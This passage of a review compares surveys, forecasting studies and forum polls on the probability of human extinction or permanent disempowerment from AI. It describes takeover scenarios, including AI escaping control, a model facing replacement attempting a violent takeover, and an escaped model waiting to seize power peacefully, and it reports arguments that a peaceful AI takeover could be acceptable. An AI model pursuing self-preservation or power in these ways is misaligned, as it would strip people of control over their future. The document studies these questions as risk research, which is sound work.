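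They ran their own survey in June and July 2024, inviting 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysing 4,260 responses. One question asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into categories, putting some answers into two or three of them:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
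| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and that public debate gives existential risk too much prominence.

Their results don't contradict those of AI Impacts. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' own respondents held similarly mixed views. About 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The open question shows what is most on researchers' minds, and by that measure the field is not preoccupied with extinction.

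The table has separate figures for existential risk and disempowerment, which AI Impacts did not provide, but these categories don't match extinction and permanent disempowerment without extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate existential risk with an answer that mentions both a rogue AI taking over and human extinction, so their category may include takeovers that people survive. They define disempowerment as the loss of human agency or meaning because of automation, which could describe someone whose job has become pointless. A ratio of more than three to one between these categories is therefore not evidence that researchers think extinction is the more likely outcome.

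Grace compared the two surveys in her FAQ, after an earlier report of O'Donovan and colleagues' results. She put their response rate at 4%, against 15% for hers, and noted that they had excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey rather than only the 4,260 included in the analysis. They did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

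### The same question at a Harvard book talk

Other researchers have since borrowed the AI Impacts wording, and a 2026 survey of leaders in the existential-risk field also asked for a single probability of extinction or disempowerment. Kestin and Soares used an adapted version of the wording at Harvard University in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

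About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched to survey responses from both before and after. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

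Even before the talk, the audience's median estimate was about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. Kestin and Soares attribute much of the difference to the fact that respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. They had also changed the question by telling respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention, so the answers leave out whatever chance respondents gave to governments stepping in. Respondents also chose from seven labeled ranges, with anything under 5% labeled "very unlikely or impossible", whereas the AI researchers wrote in their own numbers.

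The rise after the talk could partly reflect politeness or social pressure, although the poll was anonymous. The talk focused on the risk of extinction, but the question combined extinction and disempowerment, so the answers don't show which outcome attendees had become more worried about.

### The same question put to 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked AI systems the general version of the question, word for word. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports answers from 241 models built by 33 developers. Kauk asked each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered. The models each gave a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

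The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. Making a model reason for longer hardly changed its best guess but raised the top of its range.

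The models' close agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. The models were trained on much of the same writing, which probably includes the AI Impacts results and other published estimates. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models in how to talk about AI risk. Kauk therefore doubts that the 241 models' answers are independent judgements, and cautions that a model's output is not a belief.

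The higher answers from more capable models are harder to interpret. Kauk suggests that such models may better understand what AI can do, but the study doesn't show this. The models may instead have learned more of what people have written about the danger.

The study does measure the answer people are likely to get if they ask an AI system this question. That answer is usually near 10%, whichever model they use, and they could easily mistake this agreement for a consensus among experts.

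Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely cause from a list of four. On average, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressures in 10% and malicious use in almost none. Kauk's description of competitive pressures includes people ceding control to AI and AI systems eventually displacing humanity, so the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would mostly fall under that option. Both loss of control and competitive pressures could leave people alive or dead, and Kauk did not ask the models which outcome was more likely.

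## The Forecasting Research Institute's study of concerned and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, paid 22 people to debate AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023, whereas AI Impacts collected quick answers from thousands of researchers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

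The study's main forecast covered little besides extinction. But the same forecasters also gave probabilities for several bad outcomes that humans would survive, which allows a comparison with the main forecast.

### Two groups chosen to disagree

In 2022, FRI ran a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI designed the new study partly to test these explanations.

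Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All eleven had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first candidates for this group. Because FRI picked people who disagreed, neither group's median represents the views of AI experts or superforecasters in general.

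Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Few participants changed their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

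Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. Another had looked into how often *Homo sapiens* drove other human species extinct, a comparison Freitas-Groff also considered, and found the record less bleak than expected.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding caused the disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and thought about what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

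In the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the institute's online summary, one reader argued that a complicated argument is probably weak if careful people can study it for many hours and remain unconvinced. Another replied that the superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good. Nobody has a proven record of forecasting technology 77 years ahead, so past accuracy can't show which group is right.

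### A narrow definition of existential catastrophe

FRI counted an event as an existential catastrophe if humanity went extinct or suffered an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified only if one of two conditions began before 2100 and then held continuously for at least a million years:

- world output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
- a human population below one million

The first condition means an economy about 99% smaller than today's. One sceptic worked out that this would probably require the deaths of at least 85% of people. The definition therefore includes futures with survivors only if the survivors are very few or very poor. An AI takeover of a rich world would not count, whether it left two million people alive or eight billion.

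FRI also did not count it as a catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital. If AI uploaded everyone by force, that would count as extinction, because FRI defined humans as biological creatures. Deaths from human misuse of AI could also count if a panel agreed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

The 20% and 0.12% leave out most forms of disempowerment that people survive, so they are close to estimates of extinction alone. Subtracting an extinction estimate from them would not give the probability of disempowerment without extinction.

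Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, to check whether the high threshold explained the disagreement. The median probability was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure is about eight times their median for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's is about one and a half times its own. Ratios of medians are rough, but these suggest that most sceptics expected humanity to survive and recover from such a disaster, and that most concerned participants did not.

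### How much of the risk by 2100 leaves survivors

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of outcomes by 2100. It defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. It measured well-being by the median country's score in the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. That score was about 5.7 in 2020–2022, so a score below 4 would mean a severe decline.

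These are the median answers:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because humans use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
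| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The first six outcomes are the bad ones, three with extinction and three with survivors. The concerned group's probabilities add up to 15.5% for extinction and 8% for bad outcomes with survivors, so outcomes with survivors make up about a third of the total probability of a bad outcome. The sceptics' probabilities add up to about 0.06% for extinction and 7.5% for bad outcomes with survivors, which make up about 99% of their total.

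By these calculations, the groups give almost the same probability of a bad outcome that people survive, but their probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of more than 200.

The sums are approximate because medians don't add reliably. The concerned group's medians for all eleven outcomes total 91.5%, and the sceptics' total about 78%. When FRI asked directly for the chance of any of the six bad outcomes before 2100, the sceptics' median was 7.6%, which matches the sum of their medians for those six. The concerned group's median was 35%, which is 11.5 points above its sum. Outcomes with survivors would make up 23% of the concerned group's risk if those 11.5 points all belonged to extinction, and 56% if they all belonged to outcomes with survivors. With only eleven people in each group, one unusual answer could also shift a median noticeably.

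The survey measured deaths and well-being instead of power, so this share also doesn't show how much disempowerment would happen without extinction. A war that halved the population might leave the survivors in charge of their future. FRI's example of humans using AI to do harm was a global surveillance state, which would have human rulers. The sixth outcome, misery caused by AI without human direction, comes closest to disempowerment without extinction, and it received 1% and 2.5%. The survey didn't require any of these outcomes to be permanent.

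A future in which people lived comfortably but had no power would not be among the survey's bad outcomes. The early decades that Duvenaud describes, with people in luxury apartments while machines run the economy, could fall under well-being above 8, the same category as futures in which people have kept control and everything has gone well.

### The next thousand years

The two groups came much closer together when FRI asked when any of the six bad outcomes would first occur, up to the year 3023:

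| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

FRI's headline figures for the whole period, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39% and 39.6%, which would make the two groups agree almost exactly. The methods differ by nearly ten points for the sceptics because these figures, too, are medians of separate answers.

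The concerned group expected nearly all of the risk to fall in this century, while the sceptics expected about four-fifths of it to fall later. One sceptic said in a call that their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Such forecasters are more sceptical that a disaster will happen soon than that it will ever happen.

FRI did not ask about each outcome separately after 2100, so there is no way to tell how much of the sceptics' 30% is for outcomes with survivors. Applying their 99% share from before 2100 would be a mistake, because several of them thought extinction unlikely this century on the grounds that AI would not be dangerous enough by then, and that reason gets weaker with every century.

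80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reported the 30% as a chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes". A miserable surveillance state that killed nobody would qualify, though readers might take the phrase to mean mass death. For the period before 2100, very low well-being accounts for 6.5 of the 7.5 percentage points that the sceptics gave to bad outcomes with survivors.

### When AI becomes the main force shaping the future

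Some participants and early readers wanted to discuss AI takeover, so FRI asked participants for the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Agreeing also meant accepting that AI's power over people matched or exceeded the power people held over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics answered "Never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that these sceptics thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen.

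The gap of 405 years is surprising because the groups gave almost the same chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). The sceptics explained the delay by saying that some important tasks might still need humans, as with self-driving cars, where the last few difficulties have taken years to solve. They also said that robots might develop more slowly than software, which would limit AI's control of the physical world, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely or find it too expensive.

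The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises that spring similarly thought that advanced AI was likely but that permanent disempowerment was not.

The displacement date does not measure harm. Someone could agree with the statement because humans had deferred to AI advisers that truly represented their interests, or because people had gradually merged with machines. Some participants said they would not necessarily see displacement as bad. One sceptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power, but expected it to have learned human values from training.

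The concerned group's other answers support the same conclusion. Someone who expects displacement by 2045 presumably thinks it at least 50% likely by then. If the same person gives a 35% chance of the six bad outcomes before 2100, that leaves at least a 15% chance that AI becomes the main force and none of those outcomes happens by 2100. In some of these futures, people would be comfortable but permanently disempowered. In others, they would have delegated decisions wisely and could take them back. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the 50% and 35% may come from different people.

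Both dates were also forecast more than three years ago, and AI has since progressed faster than many forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. This makes 2450 look late, but progress in mathematics might not change the sceptics' minds about the danger. The 2023 study included a question about whether AI would solve one of several famous open mathematical problems by 2030, and for the median sceptic the answer had no expected effect on the forecast of catastrophe.

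### Greenblatt's objection to the definition

Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments on the institute's summary that FRI's definition probably covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse or for the population to fall below a million. AI would make the economy grow enormously, and he expected whoever held power to keep some humans around. (In 2025 he put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%.)

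He listed several futures that he considered existential catastrophes but that FRI would not count as such. In one, AI systems escape human control and take over by force, killing hundreds of millions or billions of people. The AI systems then give the survivors perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, out of slight kindness or as part of an acausal trade. Even that share could support an extremely large population of digital people. World output keeps growing, and the human population never falls below a million.

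Another scenario is peaceful. AI systems gain some power, negotiate for legal rights and compete in the economy. They respect most clear property rights, though not humanity's claim to space. Eventually their work earns them most of the world's wealth and power, without slaughtering anyone. Greenblatt acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad this is, since everyone alive could live a full life with a reasonable amount of resources. He called the outcome existential because humanity would lose most of its long-run potential.

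The peaceful scenario would also fall outside FRI's wider list of bad outcomes if people rated their lives at 4 or higher. It would probably not count as a takeover under Greenblatt's 2025 definition either, because that definition excludes AI systems that gain power through deals they mostly keep. His two estimates of about one-quarter therefore cover different sets of futures.

In a separate question about economic growth, FRI excluded production by AI outside human control. With the same exclusion in the economic half of its definition, a takeover could have counted as a collapse if output under human control fell below $1 trillion, no matter how much AI produced.

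If the concerned participants had shared Greenblatt's view, their 20% would imply an 80% chance of an AI takeover, but they seem not to have shared it. Josh Rosenberg, who replied for the institute, thought the definition had captured a lot of the risk these participants saw. He pointed to their 32% estimate for AI killing more than 60% of humanity, and Greenblatt accepted this as a sign that they disagreed with him. But that estimate doesn't cover takeovers that kill few people, so it is weak evidence of how likely they thought such takeovers were.

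One participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that did not immediately kill everyone, and put the chance of a "non-extinction AGI takeover" at 10%. If the 10% and 55% don't overlap, such takeovers make up about 15% of the combined risk, compared with the three-quarters that Greenblatt thought FRI had missed. Even 15% may overstate the chance of lasting survival, because the participant was thinking partly of AI that would need some time to use up the Earth's resources before people died out.

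### Looking for a test of takeover

Rosenberg said the researchers had at first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. They interviewed experts but could not find satisfactory rules for judging whether humanity had entered an unrecoverable dystopia or lost its long-term potential. A forecasting question needs an outcome that judges can recognise, and a population count is much easier to check than lost potential. The study's concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

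Takeover was also hard to define, and Rosenberg called the displacement question "highly imperfect". The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Rosenberg thought this was a helpful direction because the main thing to define was AI's control of resources and power.

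This test has the advantage of counting a takeover whether the survivors are miserable or live in luxury, because it depends on what AI systems could do to people instead of how they treat them. It also gives some indication of whether the takeover would be permanent, since people whom AI could easily kill would have little chance of taking power back by force.

However, a benevolent AI government that people had deliberately chosen could also meet the test. Greenblatt therefore added a second condition: either nobody intended these AI systems to succeed humans, or the people who appointed them would later think that keeping control or having better-aligned successors would have been much better.

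The second condition would be difficult to judge. Someone would have to find out what the people who appointed the AI really thought of the result, at a time when the AI had enough power to change their minds or stop them from answering honestly.

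## The 2026 survey of existential-risk leaders, and polls that split the question

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of catastrophe left out most futures in which people survive under AI rule. A set of small online polls in December 2025 covered those futures separately, and a survey two months later used another question that pooled them with other outcomes.

### The Summit on Existential Security

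The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers.

The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer, 5%, equalled the median AI Impacts found when it asked AI researchers its general question.

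The wording may explain a little of that gap. AI Impacts asked only about outcomes caused by AI, and only about disempowerment "similarly" severe to extinction. The Summit question has neither limit, so respondents could more easily include a future in which people live comfortably under AI. A nuclear war unrelated to AI would also count if it ended humanity. But most of the gap probably comes from who answered, since few people devote their careers to a risk they consider small.

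The organisers also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2033. People who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing explains about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Nearly all of the variation must have had other sources, such as disagreement about what AGI would do or what the question meant.

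### What the respondents counted as disempowerment

One respondent who explained their answer put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. The organisers did not publish that person's total estimate, but if it was the group's median of 25%, more than 60% of it was for futures in which humans survive.

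Another respondent counted a future as disempowerment only if humanity had lost control and few or none of its values remained. If people deliberately handed the world to a successor species that kept many of their values, it would not count, even though AI made all the decisions. A third would not count any future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Both definitions exclude some futures in which no living person has any power, so these two respondents could give a low estimate while expecting AI to run everything.

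A fourth respondent doubted that anyone could define the term, and asked how much control most people have over their time even now. This respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. A fifth thought that ceding control would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used, which makes extinction likely to follow disempowerment. But this respondent also thought that people could avoid ceding control.

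The median therefore combines answers to several questions, and too few people commented to show which reading was most common.

The respondents' priorities suggest another ambiguity. Asked where the field should direct more or fewer resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for "AI-enabled human takeover", such as a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Some respondents may have counted such a regime as human disempowerment, although humans would still run it, and others may not have. (The question was about where extra money would help, so it doesn't show that they thought dictatorship was the likelier outcome.)

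### Kulveit's complaint about the guest list

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, objected to presenting the results as the views of the field's leaders. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with ideas common in effective altruism and its office hubs. The organisers then recommended memos by central figures in that group, some of which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and polled the attendees on the same subject. He guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

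One of the organisers accepted that the guest list was selective but thought the memos had mattered less than Kulveit implied. The organisers first chose which memos to highlight, but attendees' votes soon decided which ones appeared at the top. Many attendees would already have thought about these questions, and many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser did not have complete data on this.

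Kulveit's criticism weakens the results on priorities more than the 25% figure. A persuasive memo about dictators could easily change what someone wants to fund, but its effect on their combined estimate for extinction and disempowerment is less obvious.

The guest list matters more for that total, but the direction of its effect is unclear. Another critic listed five schools of thought outside the group Kulveit described, including MIRI, the campaigners who want to pause AI, and academic machine learning. An attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented. More guests from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised the median, while more academics would probably have lowered it. Another commenter noted that people who work mainly on AI's present harms, or who think AGI is far off, would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

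Shlegeris gave his takeover estimate in the same discussion and said separately what he thought would happen to people afterwards. The survey's respondents were not asked to give the two separately.

### Polls on what counts as doom

David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how people could survive global catastrophes, did ask for separate figures. He ran polls on the Effective Altruism Forum because he thought people meant different things by "doom". In the first poll, he listed eleven scenarios from most to least severe and asked respondents for the mildest one they would still call doom. The last column below is an interpretation of his descriptions.

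| | Scenario | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A suffering catastrophe | Left open |
| 2 | Human extinction | No humans left |
| 3 | AGI keeps about 1,000 people alive in a space station forever | AGI |
| 4 | AGI saves about 1,000 people in a bunker while its expansion overheats the Earth, and humans eventually repopulate it | AGI |
| 5 | AGI freezes people while the Earth overheats and revives them when it recovers | AGI |
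| 6 | AGI causes a catastrophe that kills, say, 10% of people, and takes control | AGI |
| 7 | AGI causes a similar catastrophe but does not take control | Humans |
| 8 | AGI takes control bloodlessly and uses a surveillance state to prevent rival AGI and human expansion into space, while welfare rises rapidly | AGI |
| 9 | AGI does the same with a light touch | AGI |
| 10 | Some people become very rich and no group is worse off | Humans |
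| 11 | Everyone's welfare rises dramatically, but inequality grows | Humans |

Denkenberger reported that about 80% of the 21 respondents, or roughly 17, did not consider disempowerment to be doom. He presumably meant the peaceful kind in scenarios 8 and 9. AGI also holds power over survivors in scenarios 3 to 6, and his summary doesn't show how many people set their threshold for doom among those. Someone who chose scenario 6 would call a violent takeover doom and a peaceful one acceptable.

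Denkenberger then asked for the probability, given AGI, of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and of disempowerment without such a catastrophe. The median was 15% for both. Twelve people answered the first question and only five to seven answered the second, so one or two more answers could have changed the second median a lot. He was unsure how meaningful the smaller polls were.

If the medians are taken at face value, half of the 30% total is for futures in which people lose power without mass death. The share for futures in which people survive without power could be higher, because the other half includes takeovers that kill many people but not all. It could also be lower, because humanity might die out long after a bloodless takeover. However, Denkenberger told respondents to the first poll to count gradual disempowerment followed by extinction as extinction.

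Denkenberger subtracted both medians from 100% to get a 70% chance of a good outcome, and asked how people expected it to last. Humans would have to stay in control for billions of years while AI became far more intelligent than them. He asked whether respondents were convinced by an analogy he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, in which someone who looks after a helpless person may keep respecting that person's wishes out of real concern.

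### One forecast with two values of p(doom)

Denkenberger's own answers were 15% for catastrophe and 60% for bloodless disempowerment. Like Greenblatt, he thought an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity. His main worries about mass death were wars between AI systems and AI acting in a hurry. Developers usually replace a model within a year or so, which could give it a reason to attempt a takeover, probably a violent one, even with poor odds. A model that had escaped onto other computers could wait and take power peacefully. He gave disempowerment a much higher probability because he found it very hard to imagine superintelligent AI taking orders indefinitely from biological humans. He mainly hoped that people could run emulations of human brains before AI became too powerful.

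He counted even scenario 9 as doom because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future. His probability of doom is therefore 75%, the sum of his two answers. Someone with the same expectations who used the majority's definition would report 15%.

The last poll asked how high the probability of doom had to be before developing AGI became unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, while Denkenberger's was 80%. He thought AI might end poverty, ageing and factory farming even if it took power from people, and he worried that a pause might become permanent. He did want development to pause once AGI arrived, to make the next step safer. Someone who took "doom" to mean extinction could hardly accept an 80% risk for these reasons.

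One critic called several of the questions confused. The critic thought scenarios 3 to 9 were too unstable to be worth considering, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead". The critic also equated asking for an acceptable probability of doom with asking what share of humanity one was willing to kill.

Denkenberger replied that the first poll was about the meaning of a word, so respondents did not have to think every scenario was likely. He also pointed out that humans wiped out their close competitors but have spared many other species that are minor obstacles. Like the critic, Zvi expects that people would not last long without power. The critic's argument applies to AI that has no reason to keep people alive, but Greenblatt's estimate depends on AI having either slight concern for people or an outside incentive to spare them, and the critic assumes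 it has neither.

### Is a comfortable loss of power a catastrophe?

Scenario 9 is pleasant for the people living in it, so whether it is also a catastrophe depends largely on what it is compared with. Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, compares it with everything humanity could otherwise have had, including about four billion reachable galaxies that no other known species could claim. Losing nearly all of them would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

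On this view, a 20% chance of doom is compatible with a 90% to 98% chance of existential catastrophe. Nesov suspects that people sometimes argue for a low chance of doom, which is easier to defend, and let listeners assume that the chance of existential catastrophe is low too. His example is Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put existential risk at 0% to 10%. Nesov found this an unusual claim if Mann was using Bostrom's definition. He recommends that people stop using the word "doom" and say how likely they think permanent disempowerment is.

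A participant in another forum discussion gave a 90% to 95% chance of permanent disempowerment or extinction, but only a 10% to 30% chance of extinction. Subtracting one from the other leaves 60% to 85% for futures in which humanity survives with a tiny share of the universe, or between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the combined probability.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* explains why such a small share would matter to the people who received it. According to the essay, they would probably live well. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, whereas advanced AI would have no use for humans and so no reason to treat them badly. But a given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people who wanted to extend their minds would reach a limit far below that of the AIs in charge. As the universe ran down, a small share would also support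 fewer people for less time. The loss would be avoidable, because humanity could wait even 1,000 years to build superintelligence safely and still have nearly all of those galaxies available.

*Levels of Doom* uses this freedom to grow as the test of a good future, in which people can become as capable as any AI if they wish, with no fixed limit on how much they can matter. It suggests that many people are relaxed about disempowerment because they already feel powerless and yet fine, like the Summit respondent who wondered how much control anyone has today.

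Others compare the outcome with life as it is now. One reader of Nesov's post thought it absurd to group the loss of resources that nobody yet has with everyone's violent death. Nesov replied that the galaxies are currently available and there is no objective reason to give them up. Another reader answered that humanity might find that other galaxies require too many resources to reach and still flourish at home, which hardly anyone would call doom. That future differs from scenario 9, though, because people who decide to stay home can change their minds.

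Another objection is compatible with the long view. If AI systems chose to leave people the Solar System, their values would presumably not be wholly alien, so they might do worthwhile things with the rest of the universe. Bostrom's definition refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include such AI. The inference about values is weaker if AI spares people because it hopes to trade with aliens, the reason Greenblatt considers most likely, since an AI with that motive would not need to share any human values.

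Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argues that losing power peacefully could be good. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, he compared humanity to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. They lost influence as a class, but many were no worse off, and most other people gained. He also argues that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and that they should be free to pursue their own goals, as children are when they grow up. He objects to AI taking power by force, but not to AI getting legal rights and then earning most of the world's wealth.

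In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" was too vague because it could describe a world where people received less than 1% of all income but had a high standard of living. He expects such people to live on investments, welfare payments and gifts, as retired people do now, with the law protecting their property.

Barnett argued that laws already protect individuals, even though each is far weaker than the rest of society combined. But today's laws protect individuals partly because everyone else needs the same protection, and AI systems might eventually need protection only from one another. Critics asked how the law would bind systems far more capable than the people it protected, since chimpanzees could never have kept humans out of their forests with a legal code. They also expected AI to manage capital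 better than people and so end up owning all of it.

Even if AI systems treated people well at first, that might not last. One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thought disempowerment without extinction depended on a very fragile balance. People would die out if AI valued them slightly less, and would get a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. Another participant in the discussion noted that a sufficiently stingy AI might let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.
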